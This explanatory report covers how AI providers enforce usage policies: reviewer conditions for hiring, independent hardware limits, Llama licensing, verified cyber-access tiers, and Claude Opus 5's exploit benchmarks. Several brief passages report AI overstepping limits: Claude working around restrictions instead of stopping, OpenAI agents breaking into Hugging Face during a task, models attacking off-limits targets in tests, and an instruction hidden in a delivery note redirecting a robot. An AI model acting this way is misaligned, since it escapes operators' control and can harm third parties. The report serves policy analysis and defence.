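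Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, an article for German product teams, likewise reports that the duties are unchanged, according to Anthropic, and that the new text specifies when they apply. However, a company that relied on the 2025 wording to go without a reviewer now has to employ one, and had five weeks between the announcement and the effective date to find one.

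Some requirements ended for other customers on the same day. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compares the old and new policies and notes that automatically generated content for publication is no longer on the high-risk list. A website that publishes such articles therefore no longer needs human review under the policy. Restrictions set by contract have the advantage of being easy to change, but a change has no effect on customers who don't read the new version.

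### OpenAI's narrower condition

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. Such actions include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The areas largely match Anthropic's, with additions such as critical infrastructure and product safety components. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the new wording on high-stakes uses as a clarification too.

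OpenAI's policy is less specific about the reviewer. It requires a licensed professional to be appropriately involved when a customer builds a tool that gives people tailored advice requiring a licence, but it sets no qualifications for someone who reviews a hiring decision. It has no general duty to tell the affected person about the AI and no exception for favourable decisions. A recruiter who glances at the agent's five names and sends the invitations herself has arguably complied with OpenAI's rule. Anthropic's rule would also require her to review the ranking meaningfully and make sure the applicants knew about the AI.

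Another OpenAI rule, which may be stricter, forbids evaluating or classifying individuals based on their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, including by profiling. An agent that scores applicants on how reliable or outgoing they seem might break this rule even if a person reviews every score. But the policy also allows customers to automate employment decisions with human review, and it contains no explanation of how the two rules apply together.

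OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. An exception covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. (Anthropic reserves a comparable power for contracts with some government customers.) OpenAI must also approve in advance any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models. Building an OpenAI model into an application does not by itself require this approval, so the recruitment software firm could start without it.

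OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications, according to the policy's changelog. The application review described earlier had therefore lost most of its effect some months before OpenAI publicly dropped it in March 2023.

### Conditional permission under the EU draft

Anthropic's conditions do not exclude high-risk uses in the sense of paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, and the policy's general warning that its products may not be suitable for all uses is too vague to do so. OpenAI's rule does not exclude them either, because it prohibits automating hiring only when there is no review.

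If the Commission adopts the draft wording, a seller could try to avoid the provider's duties by replacing the conditions with a complete ban on evaluating job applicants, repeated in all its documents. Some customers would obey the ban, but those who ignored it would rank applicants under a contract that no longer required them to have a person review the result or to inform anyone. It is hard to know whether applicants would be better off, because that depends on how many customers obey.

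### How a provider could check on the reviewer

Anthropic's conditions depend on a human reviewer whom Anthropic never meets. The policy does not require customers to name that person, keep records of reviews or report on them. The recruiter's request doesn't show whether she will read the applications herself.

Sometimes an agent's actions would show that nobody reviewed its decisions. If the agent ranks the applicants and sends 35 rejections in a single run, without waiting for approval, nobody can have reviewed the rejections before they were sent. A provider could look for this pattern in its logs, but it would miss a customer that copies the ranking into its own software and sends the rejections from there.

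Qualifications are easier to check in some fields than in others. A provider could look up a doctor or lawyer in a professional register. A recruiter needs no licence, so the provider would have to judge from a CV whether she has enough experience, and judge again whenever the customer replaced her.

Providers will find it hardest to verify that the reviewer reads anything. Suppose the insurer has the agent score 300 applications and gives its personnel manager a button to approve each score. Spending three minutes on each application would take 15 hours. If the log shows that the manager approved all 300 within ten minutes, the provider has good reason to suspect that the review was a formality. But a manager who knows about the log can spread the clicks over two days. The log is useful evidence, but it records only that someone pressed a button and when, which falls well short of proving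 a meaningful review.

Disclosure is easier to test from outside. A journalist, a regulator or the provider could apply for a job and see whether a notice arrives. Applicants could complain if they suspected a company had used AI without telling them. However, Anthropic lets customers leave out its name and the model's name, so even an applicant who receives a notice may not know which provider to contact. Requiring customers to name the provider would burden them little and would give the provider information that it can't get from its own logs.

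The 2026 policy makes it easier for Anthropic to act on incomplete evidence. Rijo points out that Anthropic could previously restrict access if it learnt of a violation, whereas now it only needs to suspect one. Anthropic also added warnings and limits on access as possible responses, alongside suspension and termination. A low threshold is sensible for a rule whose violations rarely leave proof, but the provider still needs some reason to suspect a violation.

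Providers can measure some violations well. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%. If the percentage refers to the whole sample, that is about five conversations. Anthropic could find them because the violations were visible in the requests. The same method could estimate how often people ask Claude to rank job applicants, but not which rankings a qualified person reviewed.

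Closer checks can also reduce the privacy of the people they are meant to protect. To find out whether a company properly reviews its rankings of job applicants, a provider might have to store and read hundreds of CVs from people who never dealt with the provider. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, warns that enforcement often requires developers to monitor users closely, which can lead to privacy breaches if developers protect the data badly.

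### Machines with their own limits

Anthropic's policy has another set of conditions for customers who connect Claude to hardware that acts on its output without human approval and could hurt someone. Such hardware might move through occupied spaces, apply force, release hazardous materials, give a patient a drug or override a fire alarm. The conditions also cover industrial processes if a fault could injure workers or the public, even indirectly through contaminated food.

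A qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Safety limits, such as a maximum speed, force, temperature or dose, must be in the equipment or in a controller that works independently of the model's output.

Suppose a warehouse connects Claude to a robot arm whose controller limits it to 25 centimetres per second. Because of a mistake, or an instruction someone hid in a delivery note, Claude orders the arm to move at two metres per second. The controller rejects the order because it exceeds the limit, regardless of why Claude gave it or what the customer told Anthropic when it opened the account.

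A speed limit enforced by a robot arm's controller is a stronger safeguard than a promise to have someone review the output, because a reviewer has to pay attention every time, while the controller applies the same limit to every command. An engineer can also test the limit by ordering an excessive speed and measuring what the arm does. It is harder to test whether a personnel manager thinks about the applications she approves.

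This condition also depends on a promise, because Anthropic relies on the customer to install the controller and can't see from its own servers whether one exists. Once installed, though, the controller works without further goodwill from the customer, and a workplace safety inspector or an insurer can examine it on site.

A controller that enforces only numerical limits, such as maximum speed and altitude, can't stop a drone from following someone home within those limits. To prevent such uses, Anthropic relies on its ban on tracking people without their consent, which is as hard to enforce as the hiring conditions.

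Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the day after the new policy, provides practical evidence of the need for independent limits. It describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, and the cases concerned websites and software, not machinery, but they suggest that telling a model to stay within a limit does not reliably enforce it. Some of the restrictions were technical ones outside the model, so an external limit is safe only if the model has no other route to the same result, such as a second interface to the robot arm that bypasses the controller.

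A company could build something similar for hiring. Its email system could hold every rejection until a named employee releases it with a login the agent doesn't have. This would prevent the agent from rejecting anyone on its own, and an auditor could test it, but it wouldn't make the employee read the application. Anthropic's policy requires human review but doesn't require a mechanism like this to enforce it.

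### What studies of enforcement have measured

Researchers have mostly studied the text of usage policies and rules that outsiders can easily check. Klyman reviewed 30 developers' policies from April 2024 line by line and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy listed 69 of them, and Cohere's and OpenAI's listed 46 each. Only eight of the 30 policies restricted medical advice. A long list of prohibitions is not evidence of strict enforcement, and Klyman found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies.

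Some customers rent a model through a cloud company. Amazon, for example, distributed models from several developers, each with its own policy. Klyman compared the policies on the 127 uses, counting two policies as agreeing on a use if both prohibited it or neither did. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the others on less than 60% of the uses, so it differed from each on more than 50. A cloud company would need separate checks for each developer's rules, and Klyman saw little evidence that any had built them. If the recruitment firm rents Claude this way, Anthropic's hiring conditions still apply, but it is less clear who would enforce them.

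Klyman expected usage policies to influence companies more than individuals, because companies fear legal trouble. That fits the insurer with a careful legal department. It also means the policy works best for customers already inclined to follow rules.

Other researchers have examined custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people configure for a particular purpose and can publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. Outsiders can compare the published ones with OpenAI's rules. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found problems that concern OpenAI's user policies, including virtual girlfriends and help with academic fraud. In 2025 David Rodriguez and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating whether custom GPTs comply with policy.

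Testing a chatbot's answers in this way can be difficult. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) evaluated reconstructed versions of organisations' chatbots against combinations of the organisations' rules. Even strong annotators found the answers difficult to judge, and the estimated error rates varied depending on which AI model judged them. The reconstructions also left out some of the organisations' internal tools and workflows, where any human review would take place.

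A custom GPT can use "Actions" to exchange data with outside services. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) collected 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions, and used a language model to compare the data each Action gathered with its privacy policy. Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed their data collection. Several collected passwords or other sensitive information that OpenAI explicitly prohibited.

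OpenAI requires GPTs that use outside services to link to a privacy policy, but according to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025), it does not review what the policy says. The study checked the links for 109 web domains and could open 92. One GPT used a placeholder address that its maker had apparently never replaced. *Do No Harm?* (2026) looked at 170 medical GPTs with Actions and found accessible privacy policies for only 73 (43%). Seven GPTs linked to an unrelated policy. The first study counted domains and the second counted GPTs, so the lower figure does not show that compliance got worse, but the problem had not gone away by 2026.

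A program can check in a second whether a link works, and these GPTs were on OpenAI's own platform. If OpenAI did not reliably enforce a condition this easy to check, there is little reason to expect any provider to reliably enforce human review in a customer's office. The comparison is somewhat unfair to large customers, because anyone can publish a custom GPT and many who do have no legal department. A hospital or bank may well take its contract more seriously, but these studies did not test that.

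To show how they enforce these conditions, providers could report how many customers they have warned or suspended for making high-risk decisions without a qualified reviewer, and how they found them. Counts of banned accounts would not be enough unless providers broke them down by rule, because almost all of those accounts could belong to spammers and people who evaded earlier bans.

### Llama, a licence without a gate

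Anthropic and OpenAI can cut off a customer they suspect of breaking their usage policies, but Meta has much less power over the Llama models whose weights it has published. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model privately, so the contract is the only one of the seven checkpoints that still applies.

The contract for Llama 2 is a licence that lists prohibited uses, and Klyman notes that more than 3,000 models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used the same licence. Meta's rules prohibited weapons-related content. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta responded that any such use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy.

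Meta could declare that the researchers had lost their licence and demand that they delete the model, but it could not check whether they had. It could also sue, but Klyman explains that these licences are a form of copyright licence, and that it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. Even if it does, some legal scholars doubt that a developer can sue people who received the model from another licensee. A Chinese military institute would also have little reason to obey an American court.

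The licence also requires users to indemnify Meta, or cover its costs, if a third party brings a claim over their use of Llama. This may protect Meta from a lawsuit caused by a careless software company, but it only assigns blame for military use and does not make that use less likely.

Meta could ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove a prohibited version of the model, which would make it harder to find but would not affect private copies. Klyman thinks companies will probably comply with such licences because of the legal risk, and that most users have no interest in prohibited uses. The licence therefore has some effect on people who read it and have something to lose by breaking it.

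Meta can reliably enforce its usage policy only by keeping later models on its own servers, where it can refuse an account or stop a request. That would withhold the weights from every university and company that follows the licence, and the copies of Llama that people have already downloaded would still work.

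## Verified access: lifting cyber safeguards for approved accounts

A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse a customer or relax restrictions for one it trusts. Anthropic and OpenAI both relax cybersecurity restrictions through verified-access programmes. These programmes are the clearest example of a feature flag on a dangerous ability, because the flag can determine whether an agent will write a working exploit.

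Defenders need to be able to write exploits too. A company that finds a flaw in its own software may have to write one to learn how serious the flaw is, and a filter that stops criminals from doing this also stops the company. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that a defender or an attacker might make.

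### What Anthropic blocks by default and what it blocks for everyone

Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with a single level of access. Cycode, a security company that joined in July, said Anthropic blocked some work for everyone, such as stealing data in bulk or developing ransomware, but blocked dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, only by default, because that work has clear defensive uses.

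On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers. According to Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, nobody needs approval to review code, patch known issues or sort through security alerts. The tiers cover work that the safeguards would otherwise interrupt. Much of it is penetration testing, in which a team looks for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission.

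| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, offensive tools, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

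In every tier, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but this doesn't stop attackers who hide their intent. A classifier may recognise code that wipes thousands of machines. Extortion may be harder to detect because it depends mostly on what someone does after breaking in, and red teams also break in as part of their job.

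The tiers change only the cyber safeguards. An approved security firm is still subject to the same biology safeguards as everyone else and to the full usage policy. Anthropic also warns approved customers that the safeguards will sometimes block work their tier allows.

### What applicants must show and what they only promise

An individual applicant shows a physical identity document, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

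Red Team Access requires more evidence. An established testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and either a recent client reference or a redacted document from its work. A company's own red team must document the company's security programme and the team's experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

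For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation together with the US government. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. Independently checkable evidence is much better than the two-minute video that OpenAI's reviewers once got from GPT-3 developers. A fraudster could still buy a company with an old registration and hire two certified testers, but this would cost money and leave records.

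Applicants must also attest to security controls. For Defense Access, these include multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replacing API keys (secret codes that let programs use the account) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, this tier will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic.

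Anthropic can enforce some of these controls itself. For example, its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until the key settings meet the tier's requirements. But Anthropic cannot see from its servers whether a customer ran a background check on a new employee, so it relies on the customer's word for that.

Anthropic may also refuse applicants who have told the truth. In October it listed among its considerations the risk that someone could divert advanced capabilities or compel access to them. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass capabilities on or repurpose them. These considerations concern what happens after approval, which Anthropic cannot learn from an identity document.

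### Data retention and access through cloud companies

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. The April 2026 application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not store their requests and answers. The current rules make an exception for organisations that already have a retention exemption for Claude Fable or Mythos models, but only for internal use. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

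The exception leaves Anthropic without stored traffic, so it loses much of its ability to find attacks that operate across many requests. The exempt organisations may well be the most trustworthy ones, but thieves would also find their accounts especially useful.

Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft still apply to Anthropic, which decides who gets the model with fewer safeguards. They link their cloud account in Anthropic's portal, prove that they administer it by completing a technical step there, and turn on the approved tier. On one of Google's services, they must also accept a safety addendum and switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

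This works only if the cloud service supports the monitoring. Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, does not yet let people review the safety flags that Anthropic's automatic systems raise. Anthropic therefore limits the programme on Bedrock to organisations with a retention exemption, meaning those whose traffic it has agreed not to keep.

OpenAI has the same difficulty. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it warned that it might limit its more permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them. It was particularly concerned about third-party platforms, where it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

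### Who answers for a user in Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that offers agents built on several companies' models. Its June 2026 documentation, copied by Tech Dev Notes, explains how a business could lift Anthropic's cyber safeguards for some of its staff. An administrator creates a group, such as the security team, confirms their own authority to accept Anthropic's terms, and applies for the group. Anthropic decides whether to approve the application, and Cursor checks for the decision every two hours. If Anthropic approves, the administrator can turn on a "Cyber" option for a particular Claude model, which removes the cyber safeguards from that model for members of the group only.

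The group setting is a sensible way to limit access. A bank with 2,000 programmers can give access to only the twelve who test security. But Cursor's documentation describes no step at which Anthropic approves individual members. If the bank's administrator adds a contractor to the group a month after the approval, the contractor also gets the option, even though Anthropic doesn't know who she is.

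Cursor is not responsible for the contractor either. Any agreement is only between the customer and Anthropic, and Cursor takes on none of its obligations. The bank is therefore responsible for her, which in practice means the administrator who added her. Anthropic can withdraw the bank's access if it detects misuse. Whether it could identify the contractor depends on what Cursor sends with each request, which the documentation does not explain.

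Anthropic's October rules are stricter for the two higher tiers. An organisation may add only members of the team named in its application, and if it exceeds the user limit in Anthropic's console, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. Defense Access has no such limit by default, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation, so a small company that creates an ordinary account for a new trainee also gives them access to the relaxed safeguards.

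Anthropic also requires separate approval before a member serves its own customers with the relaxed safeguards. In a managed service, the member's staff operate the model and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a "constrained product", customers use something built on the model but can't direct it or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. If Anthropic applied the same rule to hiring, the recruitment software firm could not let its clients' recruiters instruct the agent, which would remove the problem of the unknown recruiter.

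OpenAI works through intermediaries too. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes security partners that build OpenAI's cyber models into their own products and services.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, when it considered GPT-5.3-Codex its most capable model for cybersecurity. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer blocks, and OpenAI invited a limited set of organisations to use more permissive models.

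In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. These were planned figures, and OpenAI did not publish how many accounts it had admitted. The plan was still much broader than Anthropic's at the time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* noted that only about 40 organisations were getting Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely.

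In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI controls access to both through identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. Since 1 September, individual members have had to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in.

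Individual applicants must be at least 18, and OpenAI considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and their ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem before approving them. For companies, an administrator must approve and submit the application. OpenAI limits the programme to defensive work on systems that members own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

The newest model is GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, reports that OpenAI rates it "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its risk framework. At first, only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it, but OpenAI planned to extend access to the whole tier within weeks. By default, API requests to the model must come from networks OpenAI approved.

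### A setting on one model or a separately trained one

Anthropic offers approved customers the same Claude models in every tier and adjusts the safeguards by tier. OpenAI changes the safeguards around an existing model for some customers and gives others a variant with different weights.

| 2026 | What approved customers get | Difference from the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex with trusted access | Setting: fewer blocks |
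| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Separately trained: refuses less and can analyse compiled software without its source code |
| May | GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Setting: fewer blocks on defensive work |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Separately trained, mainly to refuse less |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Setting: no system-level cyber safeguards |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Separately trained: refuses less and does some specialised tasks better |
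| November | GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak Red | Separately trained for authorised vulnerability research |

To compare the methods, OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced security work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login, and counted how often they complied. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with the system-level safeguards removed. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

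Switching off the outer filter made almost no difference for these requests, because the model's own training still led it to refuse. OpenAI chose requests that ordinary models tend to refuse, so the setting probably matters more for everyday defensive work. But the figures mean that the model would still refuse to help a thief using a stolen Daybreak Blue account with most advanced attacks, whereas it would not refuse most of them from a stolen Daybreak Red account.

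The special training has mostly changed which requests the models refuse. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company did not intend the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that an updated version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

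The later variants also outperform the general models on only some tests. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes the weaker result partly to its shorter reports. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber beats the general GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps.

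Much of the dangerous ability is therefore already in the models that OpenAI sells more widely. Restricting GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers does not remove that ability from Astra, where safeguards and the model's refusals still have to prevent misuse. Leaving cyber training out of the general model, as Anthropic tried with Claude Opus 5, would address this more directly but make the model less useful to defenders.

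### An invented screening example

Neither company has published its screening error rates, but invented numbers can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that 100 of a programme's 100,000 applicants are malicious, and that the check catches 90% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Refused | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |

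The check admits ten malicious applicants and refuses 4,995 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of those refused are malicious. It still reduces the malicious share from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 members. Whether that is good enough depends on how much more damage those ten people could do with the model than without it.

Anthropic also lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. If everyone refused in the example reapplied and the check made random errors at the same rates, nine more malicious applicants would get in, but so would about 4,745 honest ones. Real errors would be less random. An honest open-source programmer with an unusual career might fail twice for the same reason, while a criminal could return with better documents.

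The example also leaves out what happens to members after they join. If one in 1,000 honest members later had an account stolen or used it for something forbidden, there would be about 95 such accounts, compared with the ten that the check missed. The programme would then gain more from better account security and monitoring than from a stricter application form.

### Identity, permission and intent

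OpenAI acknowledged in May that before it can widen access, it needs stronger confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission. An identity check addresses only the first of these. Suppose a certified tester at an approved firm has a contract to attack a retailer's website, then tries the same methods on a competing retailer's site. Everything in the firm's application was true. The provider may see the competing retailer's web address in the traffic, but it hasn't seen the contract, so it doesn't know which site the firm is allowed to attack.

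A provider could ask customers to prove that they control a target, for example by publishing a code on the website. This would work for a company testing its own site but would be harder for a tester examining a client's internal network. An attacker who had already broken into the site could also publish the code. OpenAI instead advises customers to specify the permitted systems and to enforce the limits with the agent's permission settings. Those settings can keep an agent within the permitted systems, but a dishonest customer can include a competitor's systems among them.

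An honest customer's agent may also go beyond its authorised targets without being asked to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while pursuing an assigned task, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. Riley describes a test in which the model gets a difficult assignment near off-limits services that are easy to break into. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber broke the limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when the model was given safety instructions.

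This model-level training makes the access programme safer for honest members, but it does little against a malicious member, who can tell the model that the victim's computers are within the permitted area. OpenAI designed both the training and the test, so the rate in real work could be higher.

Stolen accounts are easier to guard against. An attacker with a stolen key gets the same access as the approved customer, but a login that resists phishing makes the theft harder, and a key that expires after seven days limits how long the access lasts. Seven days may still be enough time to do harm, since an agent can work around the clock. OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved networks, so a stolen key is of little use to someone outside them.

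In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) compares the programmes with the "know your customer" rules for banks. Banks verify a customer's identity, learn what the customer's normal activity looks like, and examine risky customers more closely. The comparison fits the identity check well but is less reassuring about monitoring, because a penetration tester breaks into systems as part of normal work, and an attack by the same person might not stand out.

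Helton, a security practitioner, joined Anthropic's programme in April within a few days of registering and did not find the verification very robust. He also reports that the safeguards let through a type of request banned even for approved accounts. He was testing his own account, under the older single-level programme, and attacked nobody.

It is hard to tell how often approved customers have misused these models, because Anthropic's help page and OpenAI's announcements from February to August contain no figures for approved accounts that either company suspended or caught misusing a model. If the companies published these figures, with separate counts for stolen accounts and for members who broke the rules themselves, outsiders could judge whether the screening or the later monitoring needs more work.

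### Defenders who get access late or not at all

The discoveries so far support the claim that defenders benefit from these models. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google. An early campaign with GPT-6 Cyber on the Firefox browser found 81 unknown vulnerabilities that its developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity, and Mozilla has fixed many of them. These results are weaker evidence of whether the providers have chosen the right people to use the models.

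Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview before it expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments in June. A company with early access can find its flaws before attackers do, while a competitor without it has to wait. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, and OpenAI promised clear, objective criteria for access. But OpenAI now considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider ecosystem, which it cannot determine from an identity document.

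*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) makes a related objection on behalf of the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Large companies can afford the contracts and compliance work, but their products depend on code from maintainers who can't. Restricted access gives the companies a head start but doesn't protect the maintainers once similar models become widely available.

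Both programmes have partly responded to this. Anthropic accepts individual maintainers for Defense Access and aims to answer them within two days. Since October this tier has included Mythos models, which only selected organisations could use in the spring. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software. OpenAI is giving more individual researchers early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue.

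A gap remains for more advanced work, because Anthropic allows exploit development only in Red Team Access, which only organisations can apply for. A maintainer who works alone can use Defense Access to check whether a reported flaw is real, but has to register an organisation or find an approved one to get help with a full exploit. An attacker could also register an organisation.

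## Claude Opus 5: leaving a capability out of the model

A criminal who registers a company and passes an identity check gets access to whatever the model can do. If the model is bad at writing exploits, that access is much less useful to the criminal. Anthropic tried to limit this kind of skill in Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model it released on 24 July 2026 at half the price of Fable 5. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8.

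The omission is narrow. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text and then have it practise tasks, such as repairing software. Anthropic left out deliberate practice on security tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes general cleaning of the training data, such as removing duplicates, but no attempt to remove writing about security, so the data presumably still contained a good deal about exploits.

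### Results with the safeguards switched off

Anthropic tested Opus 5's cyber skills without its production safeguards. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model looks for an unknown flaw in open-source software and tries to build an exploit for it. In the Firefox test, it gets a list of known crashes in an old version of the browser and tries to turn one into a working exploit. ExploitBench is similar but uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. CyScenarioBench, developed by the security lab Irregular, requires multi-stage attacks on simulated networks.

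| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model at least caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic avoided cyber training for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, yet Opus 5 wrote six times as many working Firefox exploits. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the model's greater general capability. Finding a flaw in a program and fixing a bug require much the same understanding of code, so a company that makes its model better at programming will probably make it better at hacking too.

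Opus 5 is about as good as Mythos 5 at finding security flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Its lack of training on cyber tasks may explain the gap, since the two models are close on many tests of ordinary programming, but they also differ in other ways. A clean test would be to train the same model with and without the cyber tasks, and Anthropic reports no such comparison.

The UK AI Security Institute got less reassuring results when it had an early version of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks from the inside. Anthropic reprints the institute's finding that the model "performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview". On an office network, Opus 5 completed the attack in eight of ten attempts. On a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models.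 It did not finish the third attack, on an industrial control system, which only Mythos Preview has completed.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. The institute builds its networks with common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, so an attacker needs planning and persistence more than a new exploit. A model can learn planning and persistence from training on ordinary office work. Leaving the capability out therefore probably protects well-maintained software more than neglected company networks. Real networks may be harder to attack than the simulated ones, which had no defenders responding to alerts.

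### Classifiers that stopped 5% and 42% of calls

Opus 5 kept so much cyber ability that Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to Fable 5's. A probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. The main difference is that anyone may use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code. The classifiers still block penetration testing, writing exploits, and searching for flaws in compiled programs. Attackers often search compiled programs because they lack the source code.

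Anthropic ran Opus 5 and Fable 5 on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and computer-aided design. The classifiers stopped 5% of Opus 5's calls, affecting 4% of its attempts at a task, and 42% of Fable 5's calls, affecting 26% of its attempts. Opus 4.8 answered the stopped calls instead.

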